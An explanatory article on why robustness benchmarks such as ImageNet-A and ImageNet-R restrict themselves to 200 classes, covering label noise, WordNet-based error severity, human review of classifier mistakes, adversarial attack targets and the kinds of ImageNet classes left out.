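# Choosing Classes for Robustness Benchmarks So That Errors Are Serious Ones

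## Why would a benchmark test only some of the classes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. Some of its mistakes are much worse than others. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) contrasts mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier with mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. The Norfolk was considered a variety of the Norwich until 1964, and the two differ in their ears, which stand up on the Norwich and fold over on the Norfolk. Most people could not tell them apart, but hardly anyone would mistake a cat for a candle. Yet the usual measure of a classifier, the share of images it names correctly, counts both mistakes equally.

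Some test sets deal with this by leaving classes out. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that a standard classifier had got wrong, and it covers 200 of the 1,000 classes in the field's standard dataset. They tried to pick the 200 so that errors among them would be egregious, meaning so far off that an ordinary person would not make them. The reason for doing this depends on where the 1,000 classes came from and how researchers score a classifier on them.

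### The dataset and its classes

The standard dataset is ImageNet-1K. Its classes come from WordNet, a dictionary of concepts that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets by August 2014. For the yearly competition described in the paper, the organisers cut the list to 1,000 classes. The version in use since 2012 has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Each image has one label, even if it shows several things.

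The 1,000 classes are a lopsided sample of what people photograph. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. So 12% of a classifier's score on the validation images depends on telling dogs from other things and, much harder, from each other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that only three of the 1,000 classes are people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

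To limit overlap, the organisers did have a rule that no class may sit above another in the hierarchy, which keeps "dog" off a list that already has "Norwich terrier". But more than one class name can still be true of the same animal. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) give the example of "tusker", an animal with tusks, which on their reading includes every African elephant, even though "African elephant" is a separate class.

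### From scores to a confusion matrix

For each image, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph of a Norwich terrier gets logits of 4.0 for Norwich terrier, 4.2 for Norfolk terrier and 0.5 for candle. The probabilities are about 44%, 54% and 1%. The classifier wrongly predicts "Norfolk terrier", even though it assigned almost 99% of the probability to terriers.

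Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's single prediction matches the label. The competition came to rank its entrants by top-5 error, a looser measure that allows five guesses per image. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that this was necessary because each image has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which fruit it should name.

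Neither number records what the wrong predictions were. A confusion matrix does. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so that correct predictions fall on the diagonal and every other cell counts one particular kind of mistake. Here are the matrices of two imaginary classifiers, A and B, each tested on 100 images per class:

| True class | A: Norwich | A: Norfolk | A: candle | B: Norwich | B: Norfolk | B: candle |
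|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwich terrier | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Norfolk terrier | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Candle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both classifiers label 260 of 300 images correctly, a top-1 accuracy of 86.7%. Classifier A confuses terrier breeds that differ mainly in their ears, while Classifier B mistakes one terrier in five for a candle. B's errors are more serious, and anyone considering using it would want to know what causes them.

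If the benchmark drops the Norfolk terrier, both its images and its name as a possible prediction, 200 images and two classes remain. Classifier A now assigns its 20 misnamed Norwich terriers to whichever remaining class has the higher logit. If that is "Norwich terrier" every time, as in the worked example above, A scores 100%. Classifier B still makes its 20 candle errors and scores 90%. Dropping one class has opened a ten-point gap between two classifiers that had the same top-1 accuracy on all three classes.

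### Robustness and distribution shift

Basart, who helped build ImageNet-A, defines robustness in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) as the preservation of functionality under changing conditions. For an image classifier, the changing condition is usually a distribution shift, in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. For example, the light may be worse, the object may be half hidden, or the image may show an embroidery of the object instead of the object itself.

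A robustness benchmark measures how such a shift affects accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) test a model on a standard set and a shifted set, then compare its accuracy on the two. The comparison is meaningful only if the standard set covers the same classes as the shifted one, so when they tested models on ImageNet-A, they cut the ordinary ImageNet test images down to ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

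Taori and colleagues divide shifts into synthetic ones, where researchers modify existing images, and natural ones, where the images are unmodified. The division matters a good deal for the choice of classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a synthetic benchmark that adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions to the ImageNet validation images. A blurred terrier has the same label as the sharp one, so ImageNet-C can keep all 1,000 classes without anybody labelling anything. (It also keeps whatever labelling mistakes were there before.)

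Natural benchmarks have no such shortcut. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and someone had to look at each one and decide what it showed.

### Two aims

ImageNet-R also covers only 200 classes. Its makers give several reasons. Some are practical, such as strawberry renditions being easier to find than radiator renditions, but two concern the quality of the test. They wanted misclassifications to be egregious, and they wanted to reduce label noise, the share of images whose label is wrong or doubtful. They mention these two aims together, and dropping a class often serves both, but the aims are different.

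The first reason is to make each error informative about the model. Hendrycks and colleagues report that DenseNet-121, a common classifier at the time, gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right, a drop in accuracy of approximately 90%. If most of that drop came from confusing similar classes, such as breeds of terrier, it would show that the classifier is bad at fine distinctions in difficult photographs, as most people are. But if the drop comes from mistaking cats for candles, something is wrong with how the classifier recognises cats.

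The second aim is to make the labels reliable, because annotators can confuse similar classes. The ImageNet-R paper illustrates this with the same two terriers. If the benchmark had used all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier in a cartoon or a piece of origami. Some of their labels would have been wrong, and a classifier that named the breed correctly in those images would have lost points.

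A benchmark can meet one aim without the other. If breeders who know each dog's pedigree supplied photographs of terriers, the labels would be about as reliable as labels get, but a confusion between breeds would still reveal little. Conversely, Peychev and colleagues reproduce an image labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. A classifier that predicts "barn" has named something in the image, but its answer counts in the confusion matrix as mistaking an animal for a building, the kind of error a robustness benchmark is meant to find. Choosing classes that look nothing alike does not help with such images. Avoiding the problem requires classes that rarely appear in the same photograph, or someone to check each image for a second object.

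Published estimates of the error rate in ImageNet-1K's labels differ more than tenfold. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a rate of 0.3%. Peychev and colleagues cite a later study of the whole validation set that put the rate above 5.8%, and they add that roughly a fifth of ImageNet's images show more than one entity. The different image sets and methods may explain some of the gap, and how annotators first checked the labels probably explains some of it too. They saw candidate images next to the definition of one class and voted on whether each image contained that class. A picture of an ox in front of a barn correctly passes as "ox", but a Norfolk terrier could pass as a Norwich terrier if the voters do not know that the two breeds have different ears.

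### Why a test built from failures needs both

A label error rate of a few percent does little harm in an ordinary test set but a great deal in one built from models' mistakes. A correct prediction looks like a mistake when the label is wrong, so mislabeled examples collect in such a test set.

Suppose a researcher downloads a large pool of images, runs a fixed classifier over them and keeps only those where the prediction disagrees with the label, which is roughly how ImageNet-A began. Let $e$ be the share of images in the pool with a wrong label, and let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled rest. Assume for simplicity that the classifier never reproduces a wrong label. The filter then keeps all of the mislabelled images and a fraction $1-a$ of the others, so the share of bad labels among the kept images is

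$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 5% of the labels are bad and a classifier is 90% accurate, bad labels account for 34% of its apparent errors. If the classifier is 97% accurate, they account for 64%. The share rises as the classifier improves. These inputs are invented, but a real review found something similar. Peychev and colleagues report that an expert panel reviewed 676 mistakes by two leading models and judged 298 of them, or 44%, to be correct, ambiguous, or cases where the original label was wrong or problematic.

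Human review after the filter can remove many of these images, and ImageNet-A included such a review. But reviewers can only remove images they recognise as wrong. Anyone can tell a dragonfly from a banana (one of the confusions that Hendrycks and colleagues found), but confirming a breed of terrier takes someone who knows terriers, and each group of near-identical classes would need its own expert. If the benchmark uses only classes that are easy to tell apart, reviewers don't need this expertise.

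Reliable labels also make a low score easier to interpret. Taori and colleagues restrict their natural shifts to test sets whose labels people have thoroughly checked, because an ideal robust classifier should show no substantial gap between standard and shifted accuracy on such sets. If the labels were unreliable, even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on the shifted images, and nobody could tell how much of a real classifier's loss came from its own errors.

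Reliable labels alone do not achieve the first aim, though. The filter removes every image that the fixed classifier gets right, so that classifier scores close to zero on the rest whatever the images are like. Its remaining mistakes are more informative than its score. If the filter ran over all 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds, it would keep many correctly labelled dogs that the classifier mistook for a similar breed. Other classifiers would tend to misclassify the same dogs. Even if every label were correct, a low score on this hard test would mostly reflect an unfamiliarity with dog breeds that the average person shares.

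### How the practice spread

The competition organisers had picked classes with care before ImageNet-A existed. In 2013 they added a task in which an algorithm had to find every instance of every target object in a picture. They were concerned mainly with the labels, so they chose 200 classes by hand (ImageNet-A also has 200, by coincidence), mostly ones that people would find easy to identify and label, and merged the bird species into a single class, "bird".

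ImageNet-A, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021, made class selection prominent in robustness testing, and the main reason for it was to make errors serious ones. By then accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images had become less interesting. The winning top-5 error in the competition had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained human, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the classification contest then closed. Researchers wanted harder images, and they adopted the 200-class format with them. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reported accuracy on ImageNet-A's classes the year the benchmark appeared. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) repeated the argument about egregious errors and discarded the logits of classes outside the 200 before the softmax. *The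 Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly limited predictions to ImageNet-R's 200 classes, both on the renditions and on the ordinary photographs used as the baseline.

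## When is an error egregious, and how many errors are?

Hendrycks and colleagues explain "egregious" by example, contrasting confusion between the two terriers with mistaking the Persian cat for a candle. They offer no measure, and the only work they cite at that point is the paper that introduced ImageNet. Their examples are easy to agree on, but 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, and many of those, such as goblet and vase, are harder to judge.

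Researchers have judged how serious a mistake is by how far apart the true and predicted classes are in WordNet, by whether an untrained person could confuse them, by the mistake's likely consequences, and by having a panel look at each image. These standards often conflict, so the same list of classes can look well chosen by one and badly chosen by another.

### Distance in WordNet

WordNet already groups related concepts, which makes distance in its hierarchy the obvious thing to try. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, use a measure that goes back to the first papers on ImageNet. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific concept that covers both, and its height $h$ is the number of steps from there down to the deepest class beneath it. If the true class is $y$ and the prediction is $\hat{y}$, the severity of the mistake is

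$$s(y,\hat{y}) = h(\mathrm{LCA}(y,\hat{y}))$$

Dividing by the height of the whole tree gives a distance between 0 and 1.

WordNet puts the Norwich and Norfolk terriers directly under "terrier". Above that come hunting dog, dog, canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing and "whole", its term for anything that counts as a single unit. The Persian cat joins this line at "carnivore". The candle joins only at "whole", after passing through lamp, source of illumination, device, instrumentality and artifact. In a tree containing only these four classes, "terrier" has height 1 and "whole" has height 13. The distance between the two terriers is therefore 1/13, or about 0.08, and between the cat and the candle it is 13/13, or 1.

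These numbers depend on what else is in the tree. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, "terrier" has height 2, because the Staffordshire bullterrier sits a level further down, under "bullterrier". Oddly, then, adding a bullterrier makes confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier count as a worse mistake.

A classifier can be scored by averaging severity over its mistakes alone or over all images, with correct predictions counting as zero. The second average equals the error rate multiplied by the first. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Bertinetto and colleagues' results. On a 608-class version of ImageNet, a standard network got 31.58% of images wrong with a mean severity of 6.97, which comes to 2.20 over all images. When they trained it to avoid distant mistakes, using a strong setting of one of their methods, the mean severity of its mistakes fell to 6.58 but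 the error rate rose to 37.24%. The average over all images rose to 2.45 because the increase in mistakes outweighed the drop in their severity.

*Hier-COS* (2025) raises this problem with averaging over mistakes alone. It also criticises the other average for favouring models with high top-1 accuracy and capturing severity poorly. According to Bertinetto and colleagues, the organisers of the ImageNet competition had encountered a similar problem when they tried a hierarchical error measure. It ranked the entrants in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error, so they dropped it.

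Measures based on the tree are still common. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) plots histograms of mistake severity for models that match images to text descriptions, and counts a mistake as high-severity when it exceeds half the maximum. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts the steps in the tree between the predicted and true classes. By that count, the terriers are 2 steps apart and the cat and candle are 18 steps apart. The same paper reports how often a prediction shares a parent or a grandparent with the true class, which is easier to interpret than an average height.

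The problem with all of these is that WordNet arranges concepts by meaning, while a classifier uses only images. WordNet puts toilet tissue under substances and paper towels under artifacts, so the lowest concept that covers both is "physical entity". That is two levels above "whole", the lowest concept that covers both a cat and a candle. Taken literally, this makes mistaking a paper towel for toilet tissue a worse error than mistaking a cat for a candle.

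### What an untrained person could confuse

Peychev and colleagues rejected WordNet distance as fundamentally unsuitable for this purpose. Instead, they went through all 1,000 classes by hand and grouped those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. This produced 161 superclasses of 2 to 31 classes each (the median is 4) and left 74 classes ungrouped. If the predicted and true classes share a superclass, they call the error fine-grained and count it as minor. The terriers share two superclasses, one for toy dogs and one for terriers. The Persian cat is in a superclass of five domestic cats, and the candle is in two superclasses, one with the lamps and one with the torch.

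A class can belong to several superclasses, so they can represent similarities that a tree can't. Cauliflower shares one superclass with broccoli and another with custard apple, a knobbly green fruit, but broccoli and custard apple share none. That seems right, since both look a bit like cauliflower but not much like each other. In a tree, if cauliflower were equally close to both, broccoli and custard apple would be at least that close to each other.

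The map has its own weaknesses. The researchers applied the "untrained person" standard themselves rather than testing it on people. Some groups are also very broad. The one called "stick" has 26 classes, including abacus, ski, microphone and turnstile. It is hard to imagine anyone mistaking an abacus for a turnstile, but a classifier that did so would get credit for a near miss. The test also doesn't grade errors by severity, so that error counts the same as confusing the terriers.

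With this map, fine-grained confusions explain up to 88% of a model's errors on ImageNet's organisms and up to 50% on its artifacts. (These shares leave out predictions that correctly name something else in the picture.)

### What a mistake costs

Neither measure accounts for the consequences of a mistake. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters much less than mistaking a person for a tree. WordNet distance ranks these mistakes the other way around, because a person and a tree are both organisms, while the most specific category that a lamppost and a tree share is "whole".

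ImageNet has pairs like this too. The green mamba, whose bite can kill, and the harmless green snake are both classes. So are gyromitra, a fungus that can be deadly, and hen-of-the-woods, a popular edible one. The table compares these pairs with some whose confusion is harmless, in order from the nearest pair in WordNet to the most distant.

| Mistake | Lowest common ancestor in WordNet | Same superclass in Peychev and colleagues? | Possible harm |
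|---|---|---|---|
| Norwich terrier as Norfolk terrier | terrier | yes | none |
| Green mamba as green snake | snake | yes | fatal bite |
| Gyromitra as hen-of-the-woods | fungus | yes | poisoning |
| Coral fungus as brain coral | organism | yes | none |
| Persian cat as candle | whole | no | none |
| Paper towel as toilet tissue | physical entity | yes | none |

An untrained person could confuse every pair here except the cat and the candle, and mixing those two up would hurt nobody. Most people might make either of the two mistakes that could kill someone.

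Harm also depends on which class is the true one, which the other measures don't account for. Suppose a hiking app assigns a penalty of 100 to calling a mamba a green snake, which is harmless, and a penalty of 1 to calling a green snake a mamba. Ten errors of the first kind have a total penalty of 1,000, while ten of the second have a total of 10. Their WordNet severity is identical because two classes have the same lowest common ancestor regardless of which is the true one.

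The difficulty is choosing how heavily to penalize each error. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) builds penalties into "scoring trees" whose parameters testers can adjust. This makes sense for a team that knows what its classifier is for, but ImageNet has no particular use, so there is no clear basis for setting the penalties. A foraging app and a program that sorts holiday photographs would need different penalties for confusing the same two fungi.

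Hendrycks and colleagues want errors that reveal faults in the classifier, so they evidently mean something closer to the untrained-person test. A benchmark can therefore avoid fine-grained errors and still have little to do with danger. If it dropped every class that people easily confuse, it would lose at least one of the two green snakes and could no longer test whether a model can tell them apart.

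### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

All of these measures can rate a pair of classes without using photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 paper by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, examined a model's mistakes photograph by photograph. It tested ViT-3B, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on 20,000 ImageNet validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded every acceptable label. Even when any of these labels counted as correct, the model appeared to make 676 mistakes. The panel of five whose verdicts Peychev and colleagues cite reviewed all of them.

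In 221 cases the model had made a prediction that nobody had reviewed before. Every panellist examined each of these. Where they disagreed, they discussed the image and then voted, with a tie counting as "unclear". In one case they found that a yellow car really was a taxi, by identifying a bridge in the background and then searching for pictures of that city's taxis. This stage cleared 140 of the mistakes. A second pass over the remaining 536 brought the number cleared to 298 and left 378 real mistakes. (A flow chart in the same paper gives 294 and 382.)

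The panel sorted the 378 errors into four categories. Vasudevan and colleagues give the percentages, and Peychev and colleagues, who later compared their automated method with the panel's work, give the counts.

| Category | Mistakes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the two classes are similar | 242 | 64.0% | wall clock as sundial |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the object resembles the prediction but has no ImageNet class | 54 | 14.3% | chinchilla as hamster |
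| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that is not there | 52 | 13.8% | a desk with a monitor and mouse as "desktop computer" |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | 30 | 7.9% | an odd-looking stove as a hamper |

They separately rated each mistake as major or minor. A mistake was major if someone who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, and minor if it was subtler. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees (both are large white dogs) was minor. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, even though the pieces were roughly jigsaw-shaped. Of all the mistakes, 40.7% were major, so fewer than a quarter of a leading model's 676 apparent errors were both real and obvious.

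The panel also compared its categories with WordNet. When the true class and the prediction shared a parent, 80.9% of the errors were fine-grained. When the nearest shared ancestor was three levels up, 54.3% still were. The panel also classed confusing a goblet with a vase as fine-grained, although the two are at distance 4 in WordNet. WordNet distance is thus a fair guide to similarity between closely related classes but a poor one for more distant classes.

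The superclass map does better. Of the 242 errors the panel classed as fine-grained, Peychev and colleagues' automated method, which relies on the map, put 192 in the same category. It found no explanation for another 25 and so classed them as severe failures. The panel is an imperfect standard, since its members acknowledged that they were not world experts on dogs or other animals and that their ratings reflected their own view of the world. But they could see each image, and severity depends on the particular image and prediction. Although a dog in a cat costume and an ordinary dog have the same label, calling the first one a cat is much easier to forgive. Choosing classes controls which pairs a model can confuse, but it doesn't affect how confusing each photograph is.

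The researchers built a small test set, ImageNet-Major, from ViT-3B's major mistakes. They ran three more models, chosen because they had been trained differently, and kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake. ViT-3B got none of these right, since the set consists of its failures, and the other three models got 9, 19 and 24. Most of the older models they tried, from AlexNet (2012) onwards, got between 10 and 25, but they beat ViT-3B only because of how the set was built. The best model not used in the selection got 42.

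Of those 68 images, 36 show fine-grained failures, so more than half of the errors in a set designed to contain only obvious ones are between similar classes. This is possible because the two ratings measure different things. Two classes can be similar and still be easy to tell apart for someone who knows what each class name means. A benchmark builder who removes similar classes to get rid of trivial errors will also remove some serious ones.

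Whether more accurate models make less serious mistakes is still unsettled. Bertinetto and colleagues found that the top-1 error of well-known ImageNet networks had fallen a great deal over the years, while the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a second, slightly more accurate model and rated 35.7% of its 249 mistakes as major, compared with 40.7% of the first model's 378, but the difference was not statistically significant. Peychev and colleagues studied 962 models and found that the share of severe failures drops as accuracy rises.

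Part of this disagreement probably comes from the labels. Bertinetto and colleagues scored predictions against ImageNet's single label, so a model that names the barn behind an ox makes a severe mistake, because the two classes are far apart in WordNet. Peychev and colleagues removed such cases first. They found that these cases make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve, reaching 60% for some models. That would help keep the average WordNet severity high even if the real mistakes were getting milder.

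### Attacks that turn one dog into another

Researchers who study adversarial attacks met the same problem before ImageNet-A existed. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that this criterion is reasonable on small datasets with ten very different classes, but on ImageNet it produces what they call uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

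Their remedy was to leave the classes alone and change the goal. For each image $X$ they found the class that the classifier itself considered least likely,

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X)$$

and then altered the pixels step by step to make the classifier predict that class. Each step moved every pixel a small amount in whichever direction raised the probability of $y_{LL}$, and a cap kept the total change small. For a well-trained classifier the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so a dog might become an airplane. This uses the model's own probabilities as a measure of dissimilarity, with no need for WordNet or human judges, though it works only for someone who can choose the wrong answer in advance. A benchmark of natural photographs cannot do that.

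Untargeted attacks remained common, and Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong classes these attacks produce. They started with 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Using two standard attacks, they collected 289,244 cases in which an image altered to fool one network also fooled another. In 71.1% of these, the wrong prediction was already among the fooled network's top five guesses for the original image. Often the attack had only moved a highly ranked class into first place, and such classes tend to be similar to the true class.

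They then used the WordNet hierarchy to see how often a prediction stayed within the same group. This happened for 84.6% of altered canine images, 71.4% of bird images and 53.1% of snake images. Ozbulak and colleagues note that larger groups have an advantage. There are 130 canine classes, so a wrong answer picked at random from the other 999 classes would be a canine about 13% of the time. With 17 snake classes, the same figure for snakes is 1.6%. Relative to chance, predictions stayed within the group far more often for snakes (about 33 times the chance rate) than for canines (between 6 and 7 times), although the raw percentage is higher for canines.

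An attack's success rate on all 1,000 classes combines two different kinds of error. In some successes, the model classifies a dog as an airplane, but in a large share it mistakes one dog class for another. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether the second kind should count as a success, given that researchers usually study these attacks for security reasons.

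## Which kinds of category are left out, and why?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-A's classes to avoid this mixture of errors. They left out near-identical classes, such as the two terriers, and classes that are rare, are coarse, have changed much since 2012, often form the backdrop of a photograph, or tend to overlap. They give at least one example of each kind but no definitions or figures, and they explain what goes wrong only for the terriers.

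A rule may exclude a class because its labels are unreliable or because a model's mistakes on it reveal little about the model. One way to tell which is to imagine that an expert has labelled every photograph correctly. If the problem would remain, the rule concerns the model's errors rather than the labels. Most of the rules address both to some degree. The examples in the table come from Hendrycks and colleagues, while the explanations are inferences, mostly from later studies of ImageNet-1K.

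| Classes left out | Example | Problem with the model's errors | Problem with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | Norwich and Norfolk terrier | Most people would make them too | Annotators confuse the classes |
| Rare | snow leopard | The model may have learned from wrong labels | A commoner lookalike gets the rare name |
| Changed since 2012 | iPod | The model never saw the newer version | Little |
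| Coarse | spiral | Training images may cover only part of the class | People disagree about where the class ends |
| Backdrop | valley | The model may have named something in the picture | One label cannot cover both subject and setting |
| Overlapping | bee and honeycomb | The prediction may also be true | More than one label is right |

### Two audits of ImageNet's classes

Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, checked the 269 ImageNet classes that are wild animals. They recruited 20 specialists, all with at least graduate-level training in the animals they reviewed. For each class, the specialists said whether the name clearly defined a species or group of species, and whether the class overlapped with another. They also judged whether each of its 50 validation images (13,450 in all) showed the animal on the label. For most groups of animals, two or three specialists worked independently,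 and if they tied, the study treated the label as correct.

Even with that lenient rule, 12.3% of the images were mislabeled. The share ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the images were mislabeled. The specialists found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping. One unclear class is named "hognose snake, puff adder, sand viper", although a hognose snake and a sand viper are different species. Another is "cricket", because one specialist concluded that whether a katydid is a cricket depends on where one draws the boundary.

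In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) searched all of ImageNet-1K for badly chosen classes. They started from training labels that earlier researchers had updated with an accurate classifier, EfficientNet-L2. They used a clustering algorithm to group the classes on which this classifier had a high error rate, then reviewed the groups by hand and identified 151 problem classes in 48 groups.

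The researchers also tested OpenCLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. It classified 73.5% of the validation images correctly in the problem classes and 86.6% in the others. The problem classes make up 15% of all classes but account for about 26% of its errors. Some of this gap comes from the method, since the researchers considered only classes that another model often got wrong. Some of these errors are also due to wrong labels.

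### Near-identical classes

This rule is mainly about the model's errors, since confusing two terriers reveals little even when the labels are perfect. Many pairs of classes are like the terriers. Vasudevan and colleagues counted the pairs of classes that ViT-3B confused in its 378 real mistakes. They found 481 confusions, more than the number of mistakes because some images have several correct labels. Most pairs came up only once or twice, and the two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, came up five times each. Removing a few common pairs would therefore leave most fine-grained errors in place, so a benchmark has to drop many classes to avoid them.

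Near-identical classes also have worse labels. "Green lizard", from one of those two most common pairs, is a particular European species, and Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists found that 86% of its validation images showed something else. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake. The two species evolved separately, but a non-expert can hardly tell them apart. The researchers confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, which few annotators would do for a single label.

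### Rare classes

Hendrycks and colleagues give the snow leopard as their example of a rare class, but the best evidence for the rule concerns the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal animal. Only one or two of the 50 validation images with that label show the species (Luccioni and Rolnick give both figures). Almost all the others show domestic ferrets inside people's houses. Luccioni and Rolnick think it likely that a web search for the wild species returned mostly pets, and that annotators who did not know the difference approved them. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues to relabel the class found one correct image.

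These label errors affect how a model's mistakes should be interpreted. Kisel and colleagues report that a high percentage of the training labels for the black-footed ferret class are wrong too. A model trained on them may fail to recognise a real black-footed ferret because its training data included very few correctly labelled examples. Such a failure would be weak evidence of how well the model handles unusual photographs.

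"Rare" is ambiguous here, but it most plausibly means that the class has too few photographs on the websites where Hendrycks and colleagues searched. Their filter discarded every image that a standard classifier got right, so they needed a large supply for each class. The word could also mean rare in nature, as snow leopards certainly are, but zoos keep them and visitors photograph them. Rarity in the training data seems the least likely meaning, because ImageNet's designers intended to have balanced classes, which average about 1,280 training images each.

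If that is what they meant, the rule has more to do with collecting images than with serious errors. Mistaking a snow leopard for a candle is just as serious as mistaking a Persian cat for one.

### Classes that have changed since 2012

The iPod category is left out because of the age of the training images, which date from 2012 or earlier. Many iPods of that period had a small screen above a round click wheel, while the last ones Apple sold looked like phones. A model that calls one of those later iPods a cellular telephone makes the same mistake as a person who last saw an iPod in 2008. The rule concerns this kind of model error, and perfect labels would not prevent it. iPods are already easy to label, since most people who own one know what it is.

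A reasonable objection to this rule is that a change in a product's appearance is a distribution shift, and a classifier in use will meet new designs all the time. A benchmark that leaves such classes out does not test for that shift. The argument for leaving them out is that failing to recognise an object one has never seen is not an egregious error, however inconvenient.

Kisel and colleagues ask whether "iPod" was ever a durable class, compared with something broader such as "music player". Volkov and colleagues warn that the 2012 images may no longer represent current examples of some classes. But neither they nor Hendrycks and colleagues say how much change is too much. Cars and phones have also changed since 2012, though less abruptly. Obsolete objects, such as the "dial telephone" in ImageNet-A, are probably the safest choice because their designs no longer change.

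### Coarse classes

The full name of ImageNet's "spiral" class is "coil, spiral, volute, whorl, helix", which could describe a staircase, a bedspring or a snail's shell. No set of training images is likely to cover everything that fits the name, so a test image may look nothing like the examples the model learned from.

Luccioni and Rolnick found a milder case in "jay". The world has 49 species of jay, and every validation image with this label does show one of them, but 62% show the blue jay of North America. A model that has learned mainly from blue jays may fail on a green jay or a Sichuan jay, which look very different. The labels are all correct here, and the mistakes would still come partly from the way the class lumps different birds together. ("Jay" is on ImageNet-A's list, so its makers evidently did not count it as coarse.)

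Broad classes can also make it hard to decide on the right label. Vasudevan and colleagues relied on a labelling guide that counts a picture of a single cake as "bakery", because ImageNet has no class for cakes. The same rule applies to any other baked item without a suitable class. To label a bun correctly, an annotator has to know which baked goods have their own classes. A model that answers "bakery" for a cupcake is right according to the guide, though a person would find that an odd label.

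In Luccioni and Rolnick's audit, classes that cover several species had fewer wrong labels than classes that name a single species (9.2% against 15.5%), so breadth alone does not make labels unreliable. It is easier to confirm that an insect is a dragonfly than to identify its species. The problem is probably how varied a class looks, and by that standard "dragonfly", which ImageNet-A includes, is much less of a problem than "spiral".

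This rule also limits how far near-identical classes can be merged. A benchmark's designers could combine all the terriers into one class instead of dropping some of them, but each merger makes the class broader, and eventually it becomes too broad, like "spiral".

### Backdrop classes

People seldom photograph a valley with nothing else in it. If a picture of a bison in a valley is labeled "bison", a model that answers "valley" appears to make an egregious error, as does a model that names the barn behind an ox.

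The same thing happens when the label names the backdrop. Peychev and colleagues show a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish labeled "coral reef". ImageNet has no class for butterflyfish, and the classifier predicted "rock beauty", another kind of reef fish. Most people would say the picture shows fish, but under this label the prediction counts as mistaking a reef for a fish. An expert annotator could not solve this by choosing a better label, because any single label leaves out either the subject or the setting.

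A benchmark without backdrop classes can still include errors that involve backgrounds, which are among the most useful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A model that answers "shovel" for a snowy scene without a shovel is making a real error, because it has inferred an object from its usual surroundings. The benchmark can keep such scenes to test whether a model relies too much on surroundings, since dropping "valley" removes cases where the model names the surroundings correctly.

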